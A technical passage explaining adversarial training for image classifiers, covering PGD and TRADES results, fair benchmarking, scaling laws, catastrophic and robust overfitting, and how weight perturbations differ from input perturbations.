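Mądry and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. They used a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255 each. For comparison, they also trained both networks on clean images and on FGSM examples.

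| Network and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| ResNet, FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet, PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide ResNet, FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

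The networks trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, but they got every PGD-attacked image wrong. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which they say is possible because FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbations. At smaller perturbation budgets, where the loss is closer to linear, they found FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

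Widening the network raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points under ordinary training and 7.9 under PGD training. Mądry and colleagues argue that robust classification needs more capacity because the network has to separate whole boxes around the images, not just the images. In their capacity experiments, some small networks that could learn the task from clean images collapsed under PGD training, predicting the same class for every input. Constant predictions can limit the loss an attack causes. For example, a network that always gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.3 on every image, and no perturbation can raise it. The smaller CIFAR-10 network in the table did not collapse.

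The network trained on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and 40 attack steps, used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. These filters acted as thresholds that set dark pixels to zero, so small changes to those pixels had no effect on the rest of the network. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. The adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped sharply at budgets just above the one used in training.

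Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory". PGD training became the baseline largely because its robustness held up the following year against the attacks that Athalye and colleagues used to break most rival defences.

The method is also easy to combine with other ideas, and many new defences are additions to it. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* tests its new component with three adversarial training strategies. It reports higher accuracy under AutoAttack with all three, but modestly lower clean accuracy.

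### TRADES, the main variant

PGD training as Mądry and colleagues defined it never uses the clean images directly, and it offers no setting for trading clean accuracy against robustness. Zhang and colleagues introduced a variant called TRADES in 2019 that does both. Write $p_w(x)$ for the list of class probabilities that the network gives for $x$. The objective is

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(w,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(x)\,\|\,p_w(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

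KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term trains the network to classify clean images correctly. The second trains it to keep its prediction nearly the same for all perturbations within the budget, whether or not that prediction is right. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stability and usually lowers clean accuracy.

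The first term of the TRADES loss targets images the network misclassifies even without an attack, and the second targets images it classifies correctly until they are attacked. Mądry and colleagues' wide network failed on 54.2% of test images under 20-step PGD. It misclassified 12.7% of test images without an attack, and the attack changed a correct answer on another 41.5% of test images.

The inner attack also changes, because it now maximises the divergence and doesn't use the label. At $\delta = 0$ the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero and PGD cannot start from the clean image. TRADES therefore needs some random noise at the start, which is helpful but not essential in standard PGD.

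### What a fair comparison has to fix

A new method can appear to beat PGD training for reasons unrelated to the method, mainly the choice of network and data. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares adversarial training methods on a PreActResNet-18, a fairly small network, and two of the stronger earlier methods reach 50.09% and 49.40% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with a far larger network and hundreds of millions of synthetic images. We can learn very little about the training algorithms by comparing results from such different set-ups.

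*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) makes a tighter comparison. It tests a new loss against an earlier, well-tuned TRADES set-up, using the same architectures and training procedure and no extra data. On CIFAR-100, the new loss leads by 1.12 points in robust accuracy and 2.54 in clean accuracy. The lead is unlikely to be luck, since the new method's results varied by only about 0.2 points across three runs.

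Comparisons between methods should also use the same perturbation budget, number of attack steps and step size in training, or at least report the difference in computation. They should use the same rule for choosing which checkpoint (saved copy of the network) to test. Robust accuracy on test images can fall late in training (robust overfitting), so comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last would favour the first method. Researchers should choose the checkpoint using separate validation images, because picking the one that does best on the test set inflates its score.

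A fair comparison also has to report clean and robust accuracy separately, because the ranking can depend on how they are combined. In *Robust Alignment*, AWP, which also perturbs the weights, has 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% robust accuracy, while SOVR has 81.90% and 49.40%. SOVR has the higher arithmetic mean by 0.05 points, but AWP has the higher harmonic mean.

Finally, both methods need to be tested against an equally strong attack, sometimes one adapted to the defence. MeanSparse is an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. On the RobustBench leaderboard, adding it to Bartoldson and colleagues' best network raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack that replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowers accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. The same happened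 on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, compared with 42.66% for the unmodified network.

### A 2026 challenger

Johnson and Rim, for example, used PGD training as a baseline for a method meant to train a robust network without computing any gradients with respect to the input. At each layer, the method subtracts the values before the ReLU from the values after it and passes the difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed. This gives a direction in which the network's outputs are likely to be sensitive. The method adds a random multiple of it to the logits and penalises the network if this changes its prediction. Although the method has no inner search, one pass through the data took 12.7 seconds, about as long as a pass with three-step PGD.

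Johnson and Rim used AutoAttack to compare it with 3-step and 40-step PGD training on MNIST. They trained all three defended networks for a perturbation budget of 0.075. Budgets are relative to the image's L2 norm, so 0.075 allows a perturbation whose norm is up to 7.5% of the image's.

| Relative L2 budget | Ordinary training | Johnson and Rim | PGD training, 3 steps | PGD training, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
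| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches 3-step training up to a budget of 0.020 and 40-step training up to 0.012. This is fairly weak evidence, because the undefended network does almost as well at those budgets. The defended networks differ there by at most 14 test images, and Johnson and Rim picked their own network as the best of 25 random initialisations. Their method trails 40-step PGD by 1.7 points at the training budget and by 15.7 points at twice that budget. They don't claim that the results carry over to larger images.

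The comparison still shows that PGD training with three steps gave most of the benefit of 40 steps for about an eighth of the compute, although the difference grew with the budget.

### How far scale has taken it

The best CIFAR-10 results still come from a recipe close to the original. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with ten PGD steps of 2/255 and the TRADES loss with $\beta = 5$, and averaged the weights over the course of training. The biggest change was scale. Their largest network, a WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million samples, equivalent to 10,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, with seven synthetic images from generative models for every real one. The network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% on the same test.

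To choose the sizes, Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the resources used in training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. One of their formulas has the form

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training samples, and the other letters are fitted constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. They let $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, and better images lowered the predicted loss.

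With good synthetic images, the fits suggest that network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate as each other when compute increases. By that standard, the previous record-holder was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more samples, and gained about one percentage point of robust accuracy.

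The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, while their best network took a little over $10^{21}$. This estimate extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond anything they trained, and a better algorithm could change it, so I would not put much weight on the exact number.

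They did find a plausible reason for a ceiling. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. From the results, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. Some now showed a recognisable object of another class. If people could classify all the remaining test images, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The study is small, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a budget of 8/255 never changes the correct label.

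In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the network as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. The paper replaces the final layer of existing robust networks with a distance-based classifier. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it reports that this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. These robust accuracies come from a shortened test that gives scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The new classifier also obstructs gradients, so the author had to attack it through substitute models. Given what happened to MeanSparse, the gain needs confirmation from an independent attack. The leaderboard may also understate recent progress, since Bunzel found no model on it newer than 2024.

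### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of every model on RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The table lists the average shortfall for each test. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below a similar ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
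| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 17.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models often use stronger architectures. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and L∞ budget as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and its drop in accuracy is more than twice as large.

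The best adversarially trained models now lose less clean accuracy than earlier ones did. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. They still misclassify about 13 of every 200 clean images, compared with one for an ordinary classifier with 99.5% accuracy.

Bunzel's matching is approximate because, for about half of the models, he found no published accuracy for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture and used a related one. With exact matches only, the average accuracy loss falls to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and rises slightly, to 7.9, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at that budget also trained on extra data, which their ordinary counterparts may not have had. For those models, the comparison probably understates the loss from adversarial training, since the extra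 data would likely have helped an ordinary network too.

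## Two ways the baseline overfits

A model can lose robustness that it gained earlier in adversarial training. If the training attack takes only one step, robust accuracy sometimes falls to almost zero within a few dozen batches, which is called catastrophic overfitting. With a multi-step PGD attack, the decline, called robust overfitting, is slower and smaller, and it appears on test images while robustness on the training images still improves.

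### Why one-step training is tempting

Training with FGSM takes two passes through the network per update, instead of the $K + 1$ needed for $K$-step PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that an epoch (one run through the training data) on CIFAR-10 took 25 seconds with FGSM and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD, close to the expected ratio of two to eight.

"Fast Is Better than Free" trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes, whereas the original PGD recipe took 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the difference came from a smaller network, a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same improvements, PGD training reached 45% in about 17 minutes.

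The six-minute result used FGSM from a random start. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from the clean image, as in the original method, the trained network had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% against PGD. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, saw the same failure in a WideResNet-28-10 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which ended at 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Their own one-step method reached 79.81% clean accuracy and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

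### How a network learns to defeat a single step

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse by saving the weights of an FGSM-trained ResNet-18 every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network still classified FGSM examples correctly, so the collapse was not visible in the training loss.

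This can happen because FGSM training measures the loss only at the end of a single step. Suppose that moving $t$ colour levels in the FGSM direction raises the loss by $t(8-t)$, in arbitrary units. The loss peaks at four levels and returns to its starting value at eight, so an eight-level FGSM step doesn't raise it. PGD with two-level steps stops at four, where the loss is highest. Training can therefore lower the loss on FGSM examples by curving the loss surface, without making the network any harder to fool.

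Pan's measurements are consistent with this explanation. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, fell from 0.82 to 0.00 over the same 100 batches. Accuracy against a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%. That attack also failed to reveal the collapse, so a short PGD attack is an unreliable test for this failure.

Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, found training images for which the attack step lowered the loss instead of raising it. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, a few such images existed before the collapse. Their number grew about 19-fold during the epoch of the collapse, and robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 batches.

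According to Lin and colleagues, training on these images distorts the network further, which creates more of them. Leaving the images out of training only delayed the collapse. The researchers prevented it by penalising both the number of these images and the attack's unusual effects on the network's outputs for them.

### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues tried several versions of FGSM training at 8/255. The table adds the typical L2 length of each training perturbation, calculated from the starting point and step size and ignoring the limits on pixel values.

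| Start | Step size | Length relative to plain FGSM | Accuracy against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 100% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | about 82% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | about 89% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 100% | 0.00% |

After a random start and a step of 8/255, about half the pixel perturbations reach the edge of the budget, and the rest land between zero and the edge. With a step of 16/255, they all reach the edge wherever they started.

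Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by training the network on perturbations from the whole budget, not just its corners. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) argues instead that random starts make the perturbation shorter on average, so FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate. The table is consistent with both explanations, because the full-length perturbations are also the ones that lie only at corners.

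Random starts don't remove the problem. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.24% robust accuracy from random-start FGSM and 30.65% from ten-step PGD training. Results can also vary between experiments at the same budget. For random-start FGSM at 8/255, Mehouachi and Jabari report 35.77% under AutoAttack in one table and 0.00% under 50-step PGD in another, presumably from different training runs.

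Mehouachi and Jabari changed the shape of the step. For an input gradient $g$, their perturbation is

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

As $p$ goes to infinity this becomes FGSM, and at $p = 2$ it is the gradient rescaled to length $\epsilon$. The method chooses $p$ separately for each image using $N = (\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$, which measures how many gradient entries matter. The cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is $\sqrt{N/d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine is 1 if the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 values and 0.1 if it is spread evenly over about 31 of them.

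They found that $N$ drops sharply when the collapse begins, so their method lowers $p$ when the gradient is concentrated. Lowering $p$ also shortens the perturbation. At $p = 32$, its L2 length is at most 78% of FGSM's, so some of the benefit may come from the effect that Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe. The method uses about 2% more compute than FGSM training, but it doesn't always prevent the collapse. A model trained on CIFAR-100 with a setting tuned on CIFAR-10 collapsed late in training.

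### A backdoor, or a drift of the weights?

Two papers from 2026 offer broader explanations. In the first, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden association that an attacker plants in a network during training so that a particular pattern, the trigger, produces a chosen label. They argue that FGSM perturbations become weak triggers for the correct label. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label.

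Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at 16/255. At epoch 5, before the collapse, the perturbations for different classes had clearly different distributions. By epoch 20, after the collapse, the measured distance between the classes was zero. They infer that the network had developed a separate pathway for adversarial inputs and that this pathway dominated the gradient.

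They then penalised perturbations for resembling the average perturbation of their class. This prevented the collapse and raised final accuracy against 50-step PGD from 0.00% to 21.00%. They also found that collapsed networks had weights with magnitudes far from their layer's average. Penalising those weights prevented the collapse in all three runs and gave 22.70% accuracy. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch let adversarial training recover, but the collapse tended to return.

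The evidence for triggers is mixed. Triggers should look alike within a class and different between classes, but the perturbations of different classes overlapped after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues reply that triggers are only a small component of the perturbations. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training. Their penalties work and are useful in practice, but they could work even if the theory behind them were wrong.

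Pan looked at the weights instead, tracking both their current values and a running average. For 12 pairs of checkpoints around the collapse, Pan moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights, recomputing the attacks along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on every path, but on the paths that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy. The FGSM loss therefore barely pushes gradient descent to undo the change. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy against PGD throughout the collapse.

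Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on validation images falls more than eight points below its best. Pan tested this on a stronger one-step method, which collapsed in two of four runs without resets and in none of four with them. The networks trained with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Four runs are too few to show that the resets work reliably, and Pan calculates that this result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

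The resets worked poorly for plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifted too. This suggests that the theory is incomplete. A flat training loss can explain why the weights don't return, but Pan attributes the average's movement to a persistent bias in the drift, so something must be pushing the weights in a particular direction. One possible cause is the vicious circle that Lin and colleagues describe.

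The two accounts are mostly compatible, since the backdoor account describes what the collapsed network computes, and the drift account explains how the weights reached that state and why they stay there. A network that could infer labels from FGSM perturbations would have a low FGSM loss, as Pan observed.

They disagree about where the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the outlying weights form most of the adversarial pathway, while Pan found that the damage was spread widely. Restoring the blocks of weights that had changed most raised robust accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. But Pan restored whole blocks rather than individual outliers, and used half the perturbation budget. Resetting just the outlying weights in Pan's checkpoints would be a more direct test.

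### Robust overfitting

Multi-step PGD training usually avoids the sudden collapse, but robust accuracy on test images can still fall as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network throughout training. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

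They found the same pattern on other datasets and with both norms. SVHN, in the table, is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
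| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that after 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a PreAct ResNet-18 had 84% robust accuracy on its training images and 43% on test images. This robust generalisation gap is 41 points, whereas the clean gap after ordinary training is below ten. Test robustness had peaked at epoch 103.

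This run used the same ten-step PGD attack for training and testing, so the gap doesn't come from a weak training attack. The network was robust on its training images, but much of that robustness didn't carry over to new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, accuracy against PGD collapses on the training images as well.

Making the network smaller doesn't prevent the overfitting. Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of many widths and found that robustness fell substantially from its best to its final value at every width, although larger networks still generally did better. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the curves smoother, but the networks still overfitted and reached a lower peak.

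### Early stopping, more data and weight averaging

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint that does best on validation images under attack. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation. The checkpoint they chose had 53.1% robust accuracy on test images, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint in the run.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress since 2017. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, which fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. The best checkpoint from ordinary PGD training, with the same architecture and test attack, reached 57.7%.

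Other common methods for reducing overfitting did less well than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights, masking patches of the images, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. With these methods, robust accuracy at the end of training was between 44.8% and 51.2%, compared with 53.1% from early stopping alone.

Early stopping also has a drawback, because it ends training before the network has fitted the training images well. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, an early-stopped network had only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images, over 20 points lower than at epoch 200. A method that kept the later gains in training accuracy without widening the gap between training and test robust accuracy could do better.

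More data can reduce some of this overfitting. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and their best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy. They still needed early stopping, because robust accuracy fluctuated a lot late in training and averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network used synthetic images on a much larger scale.

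Weight averaging smooths out such fluctuations. After each update, the algorithm also updates a second copy of the weights, $\bar{w}$:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau\bar{w} + (1-\tau)w.$$

Training continues from $w$, and the average $\bar{w}$ is a candidate for the final network. With the common setting $\tau = 0.9995$, $\bar{w}$ mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128.

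In benchmark results that Pan reproduces, averaging raised PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% on CIFAR-10, and from 21.44% to 26.90% on CIFAR-100. The benchmark chose checkpoints on validation images in both cases, so these gains are in addition to any from early stopping. On CIFAR-10, averaging also lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36% and added about 1% to the training time.

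### Why the gap opens

One recent explanation is that the network stops using features that several classes share. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, give the example of wheels, which help distinguish cars and trucks from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes but also raise the "truck" score of a car. Early in training, the feature helps more than it hurts. Once the loss on attacked training images is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features specific to cars, which may generalise less well.

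To test this, they measured how much each feature in the network's last layer contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions within each class and compared the classes. The overlap between classes grew until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108, then shrank considerably by epoch 200.

This is a correlation, and the loss of shared features could be a symptom of memorising the training images. Wei and colleagues found some further evidence using soft labels, which spread some probability over other classes and so penalise shared features less. With soft labels from a teacher network, the overlap barely changed between the best and last checkpoints, and the network overfitted less. But soft labels may also reduce overfitting in other ways, so this doesn't settle the cause.

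In the 200-epoch run with the 41-point gap, small random changes to the weights had little effect on the adversarial loss until about epoch 103. After that, the loss became more sensitive to them as the gap widened. Early stopping and extra data both gave smaller gaps and flatter losses. But a flat loss under a weak attack doesn't guarantee robustness. In Pan's results, the FGSM loss stayed flat while robustness collapsed. If the adversarial loss is measured with a strong attack, could training close the gap by directly controlling how that loss changes around the weights?

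## What changes when the weights are perturbed instead of the input

A training algorithm can search for a damaging change $v$ to the weights almost the same way PGD searches for a damaging change to an image. The main difference is that all examples share the weights, so a change that hurts the network on one image may help it on another.

### The two inner problems

For a batch of $n$ examples, PGD training minimises

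$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(w, x_i+\delta_i, y_i),$$

while a method that perturbs the weights usually minimises

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(w+v, x_i, y_i).$$

The attacker chooses a separate $\delta_i$ for each example when perturbing inputs, but a single $v$ for the whole batch when perturbing weights, so the maximum moves from inside the average to outside it. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* calls the per-example worst case "local" and the shared one "global". If each example could have its own $v_i$, the average loss would be at least as high as with a shared $v$, and usually higher.

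*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum inside the average in both problems, which makes them look more alike than they normally are. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020), SAM computes one $v$ from the gradient of a whole batch.

The number of dimensions also matters, because a random step in $d$ dimensions typically has only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along the gradient. This share is about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 1/6,000 for the weights of a WideResNet-28-10, so random noise is a poor substitute for the worst case in the image and a far poorer one in the weights. For this reason, Jacobson and colleagues measure sharpness both along the gradient and as an average over random directions.

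An input budget should be small enough to leave the correct label unchanged, but nobody can judge a weight change by that standard just by looking at it. Foret and colleagues measure the weight perturbation $v$ by its L2 norm over all the weights, and suggest $\rho = 0.05$ as a default. For a network with 36.5 million weights, that is a typical change of about 0.000008 per weight, whereas the standard L∞ input budget lets every pixel value change by up to 0.03. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* instead gives each layer a budget proportional to the norm of its weights, $\|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\|$, partly because the typical size of a weight varies so much between layers.

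Anyone who can submit an image to a classifier can perturb that image, but changing the weights requires access to the machine that runs the network. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes fault-injection attacks, which flip bits in the memory that holds the weights. A small L2 budget models these attacks poorly because flipping one bit can change a weight enormously.

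Most real weight changes are not made by an attacker. Engineers round weights to fewer bits to save memory, and analog chips add errors that Jacobson and colleagues model as zero-mean Gaussian noise. When the goal is better performance on new data, the perturbation is only a training technique, and nobody expects the weights to change afterward.

Tsai and colleagues also point out that min-max training is less straightforward with weights, because the attack and the training step both change the same numbers. Keeping $v$ separate from $w$ solves most of this. The algorithm finds $v$, computes the gradient at $w+v$, and applies the update to $w$. It must then subtract $v$, or the attack's changes would accumulate in the network. Input perturbations don't need to be subtracted because the algorithm discards them with the batch.

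### How much each change raises the loss

For small changes, the loss is almost linear in both the input and the weights. An FGSM step therefore raises it by about $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the general rule that the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, which is L1 for an L∞ budget and L2 for an L2 budget. Foret and colleagues apply this rule to the weights with an L2 budget, where the $v$ that raises the loss most is the batch's weight gradient rescaled to length $\rho$.

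Writing $L_i$ for the loss on example $i$, the average rises are approximately

$$\frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x L_i\|_1 \quad \text{for inputs, and} \quad \rho\,\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_w L_i\Big\|_2 \quad \text{for weights.}$$

The input formula takes the size of each gradient before averaging, so nothing can cancel, whereas the weight formula averages the gradients first, so those that point in opposite directions cancel. At a minimum of the training loss, the average weight gradient is zero and a shared weight change can raise the loss only through the curvature of the loss, but the input gradients may still be nonzero.

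This helps explain a result that Zhang and colleagues derive for a simple linear classifier. Their data have one reliable feature and many weak ones, each of which is shifted towards the correct class by a small amount $\eta$. They ask what budgets would make the two kinds of training rely equally on the reliable feature, and get

$$2 + \frac{3}{\rho^2} \approx \frac{2\eta}{\epsilon}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, a weight budget of $\rho = 0.1$ has the same effect as an input budget of about 0.0007. The weight budget is squared, as expected when all examples share the same weight change near a minimum, where the first-order effect on the average loss vanishes and only the curvature term remains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not carry over directly to multilayer networks.

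The input formula also shows how vulnerability depends on image size. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about weighted sums, the damage would grow in proportion to the number of input values, $d$. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that networks with more inputs normally start training with smaller weights. They prove that, for most common architectures, the L1 norm of the input gradient at the start of training grows as $\sqrt{d}$. Doubling an image's height and width would then double the damage from the same $\epsilon$. In their experiments, this pattern persisted after both ordinary and PGD training, but stronger regularisation weakened it.

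### Two examples that share their weights

The earlier two-input logistic regression model, with weights $(2, -1)$ and bias fixed at zero, provides a numerical example of the cancellation. Example A is $(0.5, 0.5)$ with label +1, and example B is $(0.5, 1.5)$ with label −1. Both have a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474.

An L∞ input attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ moves A to $(0.4, 0.6)$ and B to $(0.6, 1.4)$. Each margin falls by 0.3, to 0.2. The attacker can move the two inputs in opposite directions because each has its own $\delta$.

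The weight gradient is about $(-0.189, -0.189)$ for A and $(0.189, 0.566)$ for B, so their average is $(0, 0.189)$. The first entries cancel completely. To first order, the best shared weight change with an L2 norm of 0.1 is therefore $v = (0, 0.1)$, and the weights become $(2, -0.9)$. B's margin falls by 0.15, but A's rises by 0.05. (The exact optimum is about three degrees away from this direction and does almost no more damage.)

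Every perturbation in the next table has an L2 norm of 0.1. The perturbations differ only in whether they change the inputs or the weights, and in whether the examples share one perturbation.

| Perturbation | Margin of A | Margin of B | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, separate change for each example | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.090 |
| Inputs, one shared change | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| Weights, separate change for each example | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.045 |
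| Weights, one shared change | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.020 |

Sharing removes more than half the damage from the weight attack and nearly all the damage from the input attack. Much of the usual contrast between the two methods therefore comes from sharing, and would remain even if the budgets were equal.

The separate input changes still do twice as much damage as the separate weight changes, but only because this model's weight vector is longer than its inputs. An input change of length 0.1 can lower a margin by 0.1 times the length of the weight vector (2.24), while a weight change of the same length can lower it by 0.1 times the length of the input (0.71 for A and 1.58 for B). With large enough inputs or small enough weights, the weight attack would be stronger.

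The weights and the input exchange roles in the same way in the last layer of a deep network. Call the layer's input $z$, and let $w_i$ and $w_j$ be its weights for two classes. If an attacker can change every entry of $z$ by up to $\epsilon$, the margin between the classes can fall by as much as $\epsilon\|w_i - w_j\|_1$. If every weight in the layer can change by up to $\rho$, Tsai and colleagues show that the margin falls by at most $2\rho\|z\|_1$. For weight changes in an earlier layer, their bound also includes the sizes of the weights in all later layers, since each layer can amplify the error.

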